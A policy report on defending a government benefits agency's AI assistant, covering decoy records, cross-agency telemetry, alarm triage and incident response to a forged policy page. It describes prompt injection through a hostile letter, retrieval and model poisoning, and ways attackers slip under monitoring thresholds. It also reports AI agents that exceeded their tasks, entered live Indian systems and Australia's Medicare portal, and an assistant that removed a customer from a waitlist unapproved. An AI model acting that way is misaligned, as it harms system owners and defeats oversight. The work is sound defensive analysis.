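Bank details are easy to keep out of the model. The model writes a marker where the account number belongs, and ordinary software replaces the marker with the number from the record. Keeping out the files of people in hiding is more disruptive, because their claims may take longer without the assistant. If they make up one in 1,000 claimants, the team would have 2,000 files, the normal load of five caseworkers.

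To test these exclusions, the agency can add records for a few invented claimants, each with a unique address, to each data store that the assistant should not reach. It can then search the assistant's answers and logs for those addresses every day. If one turns up, a control has failed, and the address shows which store the data came from.

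## What a national operations centre should collect and how it detects attacks

The benefits agency can search its own logs for decoy addresses, but it cannot see whether the hostile letter in one of its case files has also reached the tax authority. A national operations centre can check this if agencies send it the right evidence. It needs enough to spot attacks that span agencies, but if they send every prompt, its analysts face more alarms than they can read and the centre holds a second copy of very private records.

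### Dividing the work

Each agency should do most of its own monitoring, because its staff know which requests are normal and are already authorised to read the case files. The national centre needs only evidence that becomes more useful when compared across agencies.

| Evidence | What the agency keeps | What it forwards | What the centre can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Files and test results | The hash of every running model and the name of its base model | Which agencies run a model that turns out to be poisoned |
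| Training data | The records | The source, date and hash of each dataset | Whether one poisoned source fed several models |
| Documents | Full text | Fingerprints of documents that raised an alarm | Whether the same hostile document reached several agencies |
| Actions | Every tool call | Counts of refused calls, by type | Whether a new attack is spreading |
| Accounts | Each caseworker's activity | Network addresses used in confirmed attacks | Whether one attacker is moving between agencies |

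To help the centre match similar documents, the agency can remove names and numbers, split the text into short overlapping runs of words, hash each run and forward a selection of the hashes. Letters that share most of their wording then share most of their hashes, so the centre can match them without reading them. A single hash of the whole document would miss these matches, because a landlord who changes the claimant's name on each letter produces a new hash every time. Standard forms, such as the statements that thousands of people send in from the same bank, will match too, so the centre needs a list of common documents to ignore.

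This kind of pattern has appeared with ordinary malware in Taiwan, where a monthly report from the Ministry of Digital Affairs attributed about a quarter of reported incidents to counterfeit software that staff at several agencies had installed. Similar infections across agencies suggest a common source that the government can block, even if each one alone looks like an employee's carelessness.

The centre can detect such clusters only if agencies report incidents. In Australia, 35% of federal bodies reported at least half of the incidents they observed in 2024–25, according to Cyber Daily's *Government agencies simply aren't reporting cyber incidents to the ASD* (2026). Suppose a hostile document reaches four agencies and the centre needs at least two reports to notice the connection. If each agency has a 90% chance of reporting, the centre will almost always get enough reports. At 50%,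 it will get enough 69% of the time, and at 30%, only 35%. Software should therefore forward the agreed evidence automatically, leaving staff to add only explanations.

### How Britain, India and Japan organise monitoring

Britain leaves most monitoring to departments. Under the Government Cyber Action Plan, as it stood in January 2026, departments handle their own incidents and GC3 coordinates those that affect several. A Government Cyber Unit manages risks too large for one organisation, which the UK Government says include the widespread adoption of generative AI. The centre also provides some services directly, such as one that blocks government computers from reaching known malicious internet addresses. The first year of a government assessment programme found widespread low maturity in departments' protective monitoring (watching systems for signs of attack), and a department that monitors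 poorly has little to send to GC3.

India relies more on incident reports. Organisations keep their own logs and submit them to CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, when they report an incident, according to Mondaq's *CERT-In Issues Advisory For All Industries To Safeguard Business Operations*. The logs give CERT-In detailed evidence, but only after someone has noticed the attack. CERT-In analysts also do threat hunting, searching for attackers without waiting for an alarm.

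Japan monitors its government networks more directly. Its Government Security Operation Coordination team tracks malicious traffic in and out of government systems in real time and shares information among agencies, according to NISC, the predecessor of the National Cybersecurity Office. Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection* (2026) reports that the government adopted a policy on 31 July 2026 to help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure detect threats early. MLex's *Japan adopts threat-hunting policy, cybersecurity priorities* (2026) describes the method as searching systems for signs of compromise before damage occurs.

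Ukraine's centre places sensors inside government institutions' networks and monitors more than 46,500 servers and workstations, according to the State Cyber Protection Centre's *The Cyber Incident Response Operations Centre has published its annual report* (2026).

| Country | What reaches the centre | What it would probably see of the landlord's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Departments' reports and the results of central services | Nothing, unless the department noticed |
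| India | Reports with logs attached, and CERT-In's own findings | The agency's log, once someone had reported the attack |
| Japan | Traffic in and out of government systems | Nothing unusual, because the assistant, the letter and the claimant's record are all inside the agency |
| Ukraine | Data from sensors and from individual machines | An approved program running normally |

To catch the attack itself, any of these centres would need evidence from the AI system.

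### Seven things to record

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, lists ATLAS among the existing resources for handling incidents. ATLAS gives agencies a shared vocabulary for reporting attacks. If one agency reports a strange letter and another reports a faulty chatbot, people may miss the connection, but both agencies can file their cases under "LLM Prompt Injection".

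The table matches each kind of telemetry to an ATLAS technique, except that Privilege Escalation is an ATLAS tactic, meaning a broader goal.

| What to record | ATLAS entry | Possible sign of an attack | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Manipulate AI Model | A server loads a file that is not on the approved list | A backdoor in an approved model |
| Identity of the caseworker, laptop and agent | Valid Accounts | One account is active in two places at once | A genuine caseworker with a misled assistant |
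| Prompt | LLM Jailbreak | A user tries many wordings of a refused request | Instructions hidden in a document |
| Retrieved documents | RAG Poisoning | A new document suddenly influences many answers | A false document that affects one claim |
| Tool calls | AI Agent Tool Invocation | The assistant tries to update a record when the caseworker wanted a summary | A false value in an expected update |
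| Policy decisions | Privilege Escalation | The policy engine refuses one agent repeatedly | A harmful action that the rules allow |
| Output | LLM Data Leakage | An answer contains a decoy address | A paraphrase of restricted text |

Every entry needs the number of the request it belongs to, so that software can link entries from the same request. In the landlord's attack, the identity record shows a genuine caseworker, and the prompt record shows that the caseworker asked for a summary. The retrieval record shows a letter uploaded two days earlier, and the tool record shows an attempt to change bank details. The first two entries look normal, and recently uploaded letters are common. The attempted change stands out because the caseworker asked only for a summary.

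If identifiers and hashes take up 2 kilobytes per request, the agency will produce 200 megabytes of these records each working day. Over 180 days, about 130 of them working days, that adds up to about 26 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. The text of prompts and answers still needs the shorter retention period set earlier.

The CISA guidance described in Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* separates near-real-time monitoring from reconstructing events afterwards, and warns that collecting logs does not ensure that anyone can use them. An agency can test whether its logs are usable in an investigation by giving an analyst one request number and timing how long it takes to find out which documents the assistant read and what it then tried to do.

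### What network and identity monitoring misses

NIST Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, summarises NIST's May workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the report, ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by agents.

In the landlord's attack, a network monitor would detect only a routine encrypted connection, and a monitor on the server would detect an approved program and no new files. The identity checks would pass, as before.

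A change in the model's behaviour can be just as hard to see. A new version that favours weak claims will use the same server and accounts as before. The agency can look for such a change by running 200 invented claims through the model every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. The chance that at least one of the 200 will reveal the change is 87% if it affects 1% of claims, but only 18% if it affects 0.1%.

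Workshop participants recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", a record of what happens between a model's input and its action, such as the plan it writes and the tools it selects. In the abstract of a workshop talk, Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, also places the new detection signals in this layer (NIST, 2026). The agency should record these plans, but its alarms should depend mainly on what the agent tried to do. Like its approval screens, they should not rely on the reasons the model gives.

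The report records expert opinion. It identifies gaps in monitoring but does not measure how many attacks the new telemetry would catch. According to MeriTalk, NIST also plans to examine how its log management guidance should change for AI, but it has set no deadline. Agencies that already run assistants will have to choose their own telemetry in the meantime.

### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

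Better telemetry does not solve the problem of rare attacks. Suppose 10 of the agency's 100,000 daily requests are hostile, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The chance that any one alarm is true is therefore

9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, the agency needs 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts. With four, it could check 96 alarms a day and would on average examine about one of the ten attacks on the day it happened.

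Catching more attacks would not help much, because even a detector that found all ten would raise 1,000 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500. The retrieval filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested had a far higher rate than that.

If fifty agencies of this size sent every alarm to the national centre, it would receive about 50,000 alarms a day and need 2,100 analysts. Ukraine's centre processed about 17,300 security events in all of 2025, or 47 a day, and identified 730 incidents, according to the State Cyber Protection Centre. One event in 24 was an incident, compared with about one alarm in 106 in the example. The two ratios are only roughly comparable, because software usually discards many events before analysts see them, but they suggest that a centre needs a heavily filtered feed.

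### Decoys, correlation and risk ranking

The files of invented claimants used to test what the assistant can reach can also serve as decoys to expose intruders. Nobody has a reason to open them, so almost any attempt to read one deserves attention. The main exceptions are backups and indexing programs, which the agency can exempt by identity.

If the agency plants 2,000 decoys among its 2 million files, an intruder who copies n files at random has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of copying at least one decoy, which is about 10% for 100 files, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. The decoys need realistic letters and payments, or an intruder who copies only active claims will avoid them. Decoys are good at revealing bulk theft but would not reveal the landlord's letter, which concerns one real claim.

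Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend larger decoys, called honeypots, designed to draw in AI agents that attack computer systems. A national centre could run a fake agency with its own assistant, study the attacks it receives and warn the real agencies. The researchers say almost nothing is known yet about how such agents behave. Honeypots would help provide this knowledge, though an attack aimed at one particular agency may never reach them.

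Correlation reduces false alarms by requiring a second sign before an analyst is alerted. The software could raise an alarm only if the detector flags a request and the assistant also tries something the caseworker's task did not need. Suppose this second sign appears in 80% of hostile requests and 2% of harmless ones. If the two signs are independent, 7.6 true alarms and 20 false ones remain, and little more than one analyst could handle them.

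The two signs may not be independent, because long, complicated letters could both confuse the detector and lead the assistant to try unusual actions. If 20% of the falsely flagged requests also show the second sign, 200 false alarms remain, and the agency needs about nine analysts. The agency should measure this overlap on its own harmless requests before relying on the two signs together.

Risk ranking puts the alarms that could involve the most harm first. If 5% of requests can change a record, only about 50 of the 1,000 false alarms will involve such requests. If eight of the ten attacks also involve them, analysts who check this group first will find 7.6 of those eight. The ranking also has to account for how much data a request reads, or alarms about thieves who only copy records will always rank last.

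| Method | Attacks found per day | False alarms to check | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 42 |
| Detector and an independent second sign | 7.6 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Detector and an overlapping second sign | 7.6 | 200 | 8.7 |
| Detector, only for requests that can change a record | 7.6 | 50 | 2.4 |

Correlation and ranking both save analysts a lot of work but leave about two more attacks a day unexamined. That is acceptable only if the permissions described earlier limit what those attacks can do. Analysts should also check a random sample of the discarded alarms, because an attacker who learns the rules will try to avoid matching them.

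Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want AI companies and defenders to develop AI systems that sort and interpret alarms. If such a system cut each check from 20 minutes to two, four analysts could check every alarm the detector produced. But the system would have to read the same hostile text that may have misled the assistant. It should therefore have no tools, and it should be able to reorder alarms but not close them.

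### The intrusions that nobody noticed in India

In October 2026, CERT-In issued an advisory called *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* after AI developers told it that their agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks during research and testing and entered live Indian systems. According to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems*, the agents read business records containing personal and confidential data. None of the affected organisations had detected this. In every case, the developer found it in an internal review and disclosed it.

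CERT-In found a separate criminal campaign through its own threat hunting. The criminals used publicly available AI tools, which cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. They returned within days to organisations that had fixed only some of their weaknesses. Mint reports in a follow-up explainer that government bodies were among those affected. It adds that CERT-In did not name them or the AI companies, and gave no figures for the scale of the breaches.

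The advisory is good evidence that such intrusions can go unnoticed. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the first group of cases includes only intrusions that developers found and chose to disclose. Nobody knows how many they missed, or how many attempts other organisations blocked without CERT-In hearing about them.

The agents got in with credentials that organisations had left in configuration files and public code, or through cloud accounts with too many permissions. Identity monitoring would have recorded a valid login, so the agents' behaviour afterwards offered a better chance of detection. CERT-In recommends measuring activity by the second and raising an alarm at bulk reads or rapid attempts to list a system's contents. It also recommends giving each run of an agent a separate short-lived identity, keeping a tamper-resistant record of the agent's actions, and retaining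 logs for at least 180 days. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) gives the fullest account of this advice.

An agent that reads one file a second gets through 30 files, a normal day's work for a caseworker, in half a minute. A nightly count would reveal the theft only after the agent had read 28,800 files in an eight-hour day. An attacker can avoid a per-second alarm by slowing down, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to stay below such thresholds. But an agent that opens only 30 files a day needs 100 days to read 3,000, which gives the agency time to detect it with decoys. The attacker could go faster by using many stolen accounts, so the agency also has to compare activity across accounts.

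Decoy credentials would also help detect this kind of attack. The agency can leave a fake access key in a configuration file and raise an alarm when anyone tries to use it. An agent that collects every key it finds would probably try the fake one.

AI developers can sometimes see evidence of an attack that its victims cannot. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, in September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that had used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Each target could observe only the attack on itself. The researchers propose an international exchange in which AI developers and cloud companies would pool such evidence. The exchange could still miss attacks, because attackers can divide the work among several companies' models or run an open-weight model on their own machines.

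Late discovery also happens outside India. The head of a security company told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. In response to the recent cases, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, called for real-time oversight and warned that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

### Finding weaknesses before attackers do

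CERT-In traced all the recent agent-driven incidents it had observed to conventional weaknesses such as exposed keys, forgotten test services and unpatched software. Finding these weaknesses before attackers do leaves the operations centre with fewer attacks to detect.

Britain's Vulnerability Monitoring Service continuously scans 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 kinds of weakness. It alerts the affected organisation and tracks the problem until someone fixes it. The UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* requires all government organisations to let the service monitor their internet-facing systems. The government reported the results in a February 2026 press release, *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*.

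| Kind of weakness | Median repair time before | Median repair time after |
|---|---|---|
| In domain names, the internet's address system | 50 days | 8 days |
| All others | 53 days | 32 days |

The widely quoted fall from 50 days to eight covers only domain-name weaknesses. Such a weakness could let an attacker redirect claimants to a fake benefits website, so the improvement is valuable, but it has little to do with the security of a model server. The second row is more relevant to the assistant, and 32 days is a long time when attackers can exploit a newly disclosed flaw within days. The times also run from the alert to the repair, so they exclude the period before the service found the weakness, although the press release's main text suggests that a flaw used to go unnoticed for nearly two months.

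AI does not appear to explain the fall either. The press release attributes it to scanning tools, clearer instructions and tracking. AI became linked to the fall in October 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, cited the figures while announcing that the government would use leading AI models to find weaknesses in its systems.

In an earlier, separate project, GC3 ran weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used AI models to examine the government's published code. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. The organisations fixed all the critical flaws, including some that could have let attackers bypass logins or run their own code.

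One team passed each code repository through six AI agents, which read and challenged each other's conclusions before a person checked the result. Another ran conventional scanners first, then had models investigate the findings. In one serious case, an outsider could post a comment on a proposed code change and make an automated system run part of the comment as a command. Prompt injection is possible because AI systems can confuse data with instructions in the same way.

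The £32 leaves out staff time, and other safeguards already covered some of the problems found. Participants found that AI reported possible flaws much faster than people could check them. At an hour each, checking 407 findings would take one person about ten weeks. The project also doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. But the cost is low enough for the benefits agency to examine the assistant's own code this way before each major release, provided it sets aside time for the repairs.

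### Are central prompt logs surveillance?

Finding flaws in code requires little personal data, but monitoring a caseworker's prompts can reveal a claimant's illness, debts or violent partner, as well as how the caseworker works. A centre that collected all prompts could search the private details of people who had only asked for help, and a later government could use the same archive to look for political opponents or underperforming staff.

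Japan faces a related dispute over active cyber defence, a broader programme that includes monitoring communications within the country and across its borders. The government decided to begin it on 1 October 2026. Jiji Press's *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) reports concerns that the programme could violate the constitution's guarantee of confidential communications, because it applies even in peacetime. Government prompts are official records rather than private messages, which makes the agency's own monitoring easier to justify but does not give other parts of government a reason to read them.

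A central archive would also attract thieves. Over 30 days, or about 22 working days, each agency would send it about 2.2 million prompts, and fifty agencies of this size would send 110 million. Participants in NIST's workshop recognised that keeping prompts and outputs for investigators conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them, according to MeriTalk. The UK government's *Privacy notice for management of cyber security events* (2025) describes it as possible but unlikely that GC3's incident reports will contain personal information. If agencies attached full prompts, the reports would almost certainly contain it.

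There is a real argument on the other side. When analysts discover a new attack, they want to know whether anyone has used it before, and counts and hashes may not be enough to answer that. The centre can get most of this benefit by sending its searches to the agencies:

1. The centre writes a search for the new attack's wording and signs it.
2. Each agency's software runs the search on its own logs.
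3. The agency returns the number of matches and their request numbers, without any text.
4. If the centre needs the text of a particular request, an official at the agency has to approve its release, and the log records who read it.

This takes longer than searching one archive, and it cannot find prompts that an agency has deleted. It also depends on agencies with weak monitoring, so the centre may have to install and maintain the search software for them. The searches can be intrusive, since a search for someone's name would reveal whether that person claims benefits. The agency's software should therefore reject searches for names, addresses and account numbers unless a senior official has approved them.

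On balance, the objection is valid for storing prompts centrally but weak for forwarding model hashes, counts and fingerprints. Even that limited data would help an attacker, because the list of models shows which agencies run a model with a known flaw. The centre should protect the list as strictly as an agency protects its control plane.

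## Responding to an incident and telling those affected

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency notices that the assistant has given the wrong savings limit. The error came from a forged page in the policy library that gives the limit as 6,000 instead of 10,000. The page has been there for 40 working days. In that time the assistant answered 4 million requests and, according to the retrieval log, used the page in 8,000 of them (0.2%). Some claimants have probably lost money they were entitled to.

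The agency has to classify the incident, contain it, preserve the evidence, remove the cause, restore the service and notify the people and authorities concerned. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, keeps this familiar sequence for AI systems but changes much of the work involved.

### Classifying the incident

At its May 2026 workshop, NIST proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on an AI system and harm from a system's misuse or malfunction. This incident is an attack if an intruder planted the page and a malfunction if an employee uploaded an old draft by mistake, though the 8,000 answers are the same either way. The agency won't know the cause on the first morning. It should assume an attack until investigators rule one out, because an intruder may still have access.

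AI systems can cause harm without an attacker. An August 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not undo the removal.

NIST's main incident guide, SP 800-61, is weaker on cases like this. It dates from 2004, and *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the 2025 revision as guidance for cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk reports that NIST now plans a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and is considering a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended harm. Neither part has a deadline, so an agency has to write its own plan for malfunctions.

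It also needs a suitable measure of severity. The number of claims affected and whether any payments changed are better guides to how many people to call in than the number of infected machines, which would be zero for the forged page.

### Why isolating one machine may not stop an agent

Responders usually contain an intrusion by disconnecting the infected machine. That would not help here, because every copy of the assistant searches the same library. Disconnecting a machine may also fail to stop an agent that is taking harmful actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that, according to NIST Internal Report 8621, isolating a single host may not prevent further unauthorised activity because an agent can reach many tools and connected services. Work that the benefits assistant has already passed to another agent, or placed in the queue for letters,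 will continue after the assistant's server is disconnected. A thief who has copied the assistant's certificate can keep using it from another machine.

Responders therefore have to withdraw the agent's authority as well:

1. The policy engine refuses the assistant's identity for the dangerous actions, or for everything.
2. The gateways close sessions that are already open.
3. The identity service stops renewing the assistant's certificates, and staff replace any long-lived keys it could read.
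4. Staff pause the queues and any other agents that have accepted work from it.

Waiting for credentials to expire is too slow. The assistant handles about 12,500 requests an hour, so if a certificate lasts an hour and 5% of requests can change a record, about 625 such requests could go through before the certificate expires.

The NIST report also discusses containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. The benefits agency could remove the assistant's permission to propose changes to records and still let it summarise claims. The report lists this type of containment among the areas that need more attention, so the agency should test removing the permission before relying on it.

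Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. This is a good reason to let software withdraw permissions automatically, for example after 20 refused actions in a minute, and to require a person to restore them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the guidance calls for shutdown policies that also cover failures of the monitoring system. At the benefits agency, an assistant whose logs stop arriving should lose the ability to change anything.

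### Evidence that an investigator cannot recreate

The Coalition for Secure AI advises making forensic copies before containment. Copying first can delay stopping an agent, but some of the containment measures the Coalition lists, such as resetting an agent's memory or purging its conversation history, destroy evidence. The agency can avoid most of this conflict by revoking credentials first, which erases nothing, then copying the evidence, and only then clearing memory or deleting files. Before removing the forged page, staff should save the page, its provenance record, the search index, the assistant's standing instructions and the model's version number.

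Investigators of an ordinary program can often run it again with the same input and watch the fault recur. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a different answer. The library and the model may also have changed since. Suppose a harmful answer appears once in 50 runs. An investigator who repeats the request 20 times has a 33% chance of seeing it,

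1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

and needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance. Even then, the repeat shows what the model can do, not what it told a particular caseworker. Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends keeping the original output, along with the prompts, settings and records of calls to outside tools.

The benefits agency deletes that text after 30 days, or about 22 working days, so it can read only about 4,400 of the 8,000 answers. For the other 3,600, the log records the caseworker, the claim and the documents used, and investigators have to check the decision in the claim file. The agency should suspend deletion as soon as it declares an incident, because otherwise it loses another 200 affected answers each working day.

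AI can help sort this material, but the Coalition warns that attackers may also target AI forensic tools. These tools should therefore run in isolation and be unable to alter the originals.

### Shut down, roll back or continue with limits

| Option | Effect on the forged page | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the assistant | Stops all new wrong answers | At five minutes per request, each caseworker loses 100 minutes a day |
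| Roll back the model | None, because the older model would read the same library | Loses improvements for no benefit |
| Roll back the whole library by 40 working days | Removes the page | Also removes every genuine rule change since then |
| Continue with limits | Removes the page and blocks answers about savings limits | Another forged page may still be in the library |

The agency should keep the assistant running with limits. It should disconnect the assistant from the whole policy library while software compares every page with the issuing department's original. The assistant can still summarise claims during this check. If all the other pages match and nobody unauthorised can still edit the library, the agency should restore read-only access without the forged page. Caseworkers should look up savings limits themselves until the fix has passed its tests. If investigators find that the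 intruder can still change records, they should shut the assistant down completely.

If the weights were poisoned, rolling back to a version that predates the poisoning would be the right choice. The agency can do that only if it has kept the older version and knows which data trained it.

In the Coalition's example of how to divide responsibilities, the incident commander, who leads the response, is accountable for taking a model offline. An engineer does the work, and lawyers are consulted. The benefits agency should let its commander on duty stop the assistant without asking anyone, since stopping it too late may leave claimants without their payments, while an unnecessary stop wastes some working time. Both the head of security and the head of benefit payments should have to agree before it is restarted. The national operations centre can warn other departments about the page, but it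 does not know enough about the agency's work to decide whether caseworkers can manage without the assistant.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, proposes judging an organisation's readiness by observability, which helps responders find the cause of an incident, and controllability, which lets them contain a fault locally. For example, an agency has observability but lacks controllability if it can trace 8,000 answers to one page but can only switch the whole assistant on or off.

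### Removing the cause and restoring the service

To learn how the page got there, investigators should use the provenance ledger to find the account that added it and the person who approved it, then check everything else either of them added or approved. Besides deleting the page, staff have to remove its passages from the search index and delete saved answers based on them. If any of the 8,000 answers entered a training set, the agency has to remove them and retrain any model trained on them.

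The Coalition recommends trying to reproduce the attack after the repair. At the benefits agency, a tester could submit a harmless false page through the same route and confirm that the approval system stops it. According to The Vanguard USA, the US practices also require operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown switches work before restarting agents. One office should then use the restored assistant for a few days before all 5,000 caseworkers do.

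### Reviewing 8,000 answers and telling claimants

Reviewing 8,000 answers at ten minutes each takes about 1,330 hours, or a week's work for 33 people. The agency can find most of the harm sooner by first reviewing answers to people with savings between 6,000 and 10,000, the only people the forged limit affects. Ordinary software can pick them out of the claims database. If they account for 5% of the answers, two people can review those 400 in a week.

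The recorded savings may be out of date, so staff should also check a random 300 of the remaining 7,600 answers. If they find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 7,600, or 76 answers, led to a wrong decision. If they find several errors, the agency should review all 7,600.

The agency should correct each wrong decision and pay what it owes without making the claimant apply again. Its letter should explain in plain words that the assistant used a false document, what the agency has changed and how to challenge the result. The letter should contain no links and ask for no bank details, because fraudsters will probably copy it. The agency also needs a public notice to reach people whom a caseworker told by phone not to bother applying, since they may have no claim on file.

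### Who must report what, and how fast

The legal deadlines fall long before the review ends. If the agency learns of the page at 10 a.m. on Monday, India's deadline would be 4 p.m. that day and the EU's first deadline would be 10 a.m. on Tuesday. The first report therefore has to give estimates, which the agency corrects later.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Would they cover a page uploaded by mistake? |
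|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2, on cybersecurity | Essential and important organisations, including central government bodies, to the national response team or regulator | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month later | Possibly, if it seriously damages a service or harms people |
| EU: GDPR, on personal data | The organisation responsible for the data, to the data protection authority; also to the people affected if their risk is high | 72 hours for the authority; "without undue delay" for people | Usually not, because it requires a breach of security |
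| EU: AI Act | The provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, if the result is a "serious incident", such as a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| India: CERT-In directions of 2022 | Companies and government bodies, to CERT-In | 6 hours after noticing | Probably not; the entry on AI covers attacks and suspicious activity |
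| US: federal agencies | The agency, to CISA; also to Congress for a major incident | 1 hour after its security team identifies the incident; 7 days for Congress | Doubtful |
| US: critical infrastructure, under a 2022 law | Covered operators, to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 after a ransom payment, once CISA's final rule applies | No |
| US: October 2026 practices | AI developers, to centres at NIST and the NSA | Voluntary | No; they cover agents that exceed their instructions |

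In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so an agency in the EU needs to check which rules currently apply. The AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions for preparatory work. An agency that builds its own assistant may count as the provider and have to report the assistant's failures itself.

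A page forged by an intruder would trigger several of these duties, but an employee's mistake with the same result might trigger none outside the EU. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Microsoft raised a related problem, with both telling NIST that SP 800-61 and FISMA, the US law on federal information security, do not fit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm.

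The new US definition of an AI "control incident" covers only significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. It leaves out cases where an assistant follows instructions in a hostile letter, because an attacker gave those instructions. It also leaves out cases where an assistant accurately repeats a policy page that is wrong, because the assistant has broken no limit.

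*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggests a mandatory repository of AI incidents under federal oversight, with a channel for anonymous reports like the one in aviation. The repository would capture failures that involve no intruder if the law defined incidents by the harm done. Without waiting for such a law, the benefits agency can set an internal rule to report any AI fault affecting more than, say, 50 claims to the national centre within 24 hours, whatever the cause.

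### The Medicare breach

Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report break-ins by their agents when an OpenAI agent entered a government health portal in June 2026. OpenAI was running an internal test in which the agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament.

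The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

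The government agreed that the direct harm was minor. Defence minister Richard Marles said the portal held national totals and no individual claims or medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). He also described the agent's contact with three other sites, including the institute's, as "entirely normal" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). That description is hard to reconcile with the later account of a failed attempt to get non-public data from the institute.

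| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
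| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber coordinator have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the 29 days between its discovery and its email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. Both complaints are fair, but the government was slow too. Services Australia's security operations centre operates 24 hours a day, yet the email waited almost 36 hours, and the agency began validating it only after the weekend.

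A rule requiring a warning within 72 hours of OpenAI's discovery would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, to 15 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, or the nine days the news took to reach the Prime Minister's office. Better monitoring of the portal might have saved much more time. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, but the government has not published the findings.

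Government services minister Katy Gallagher asked for the old portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform, and the government ordered departments to review the security of outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* included reporting duties and how officials escalate incidents in its scope.

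On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify it quickly. Albanese described the recommendations as including mandatory reporting, but the published recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review also recommends that officials explore legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. Another recommendation raises the possibility of making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

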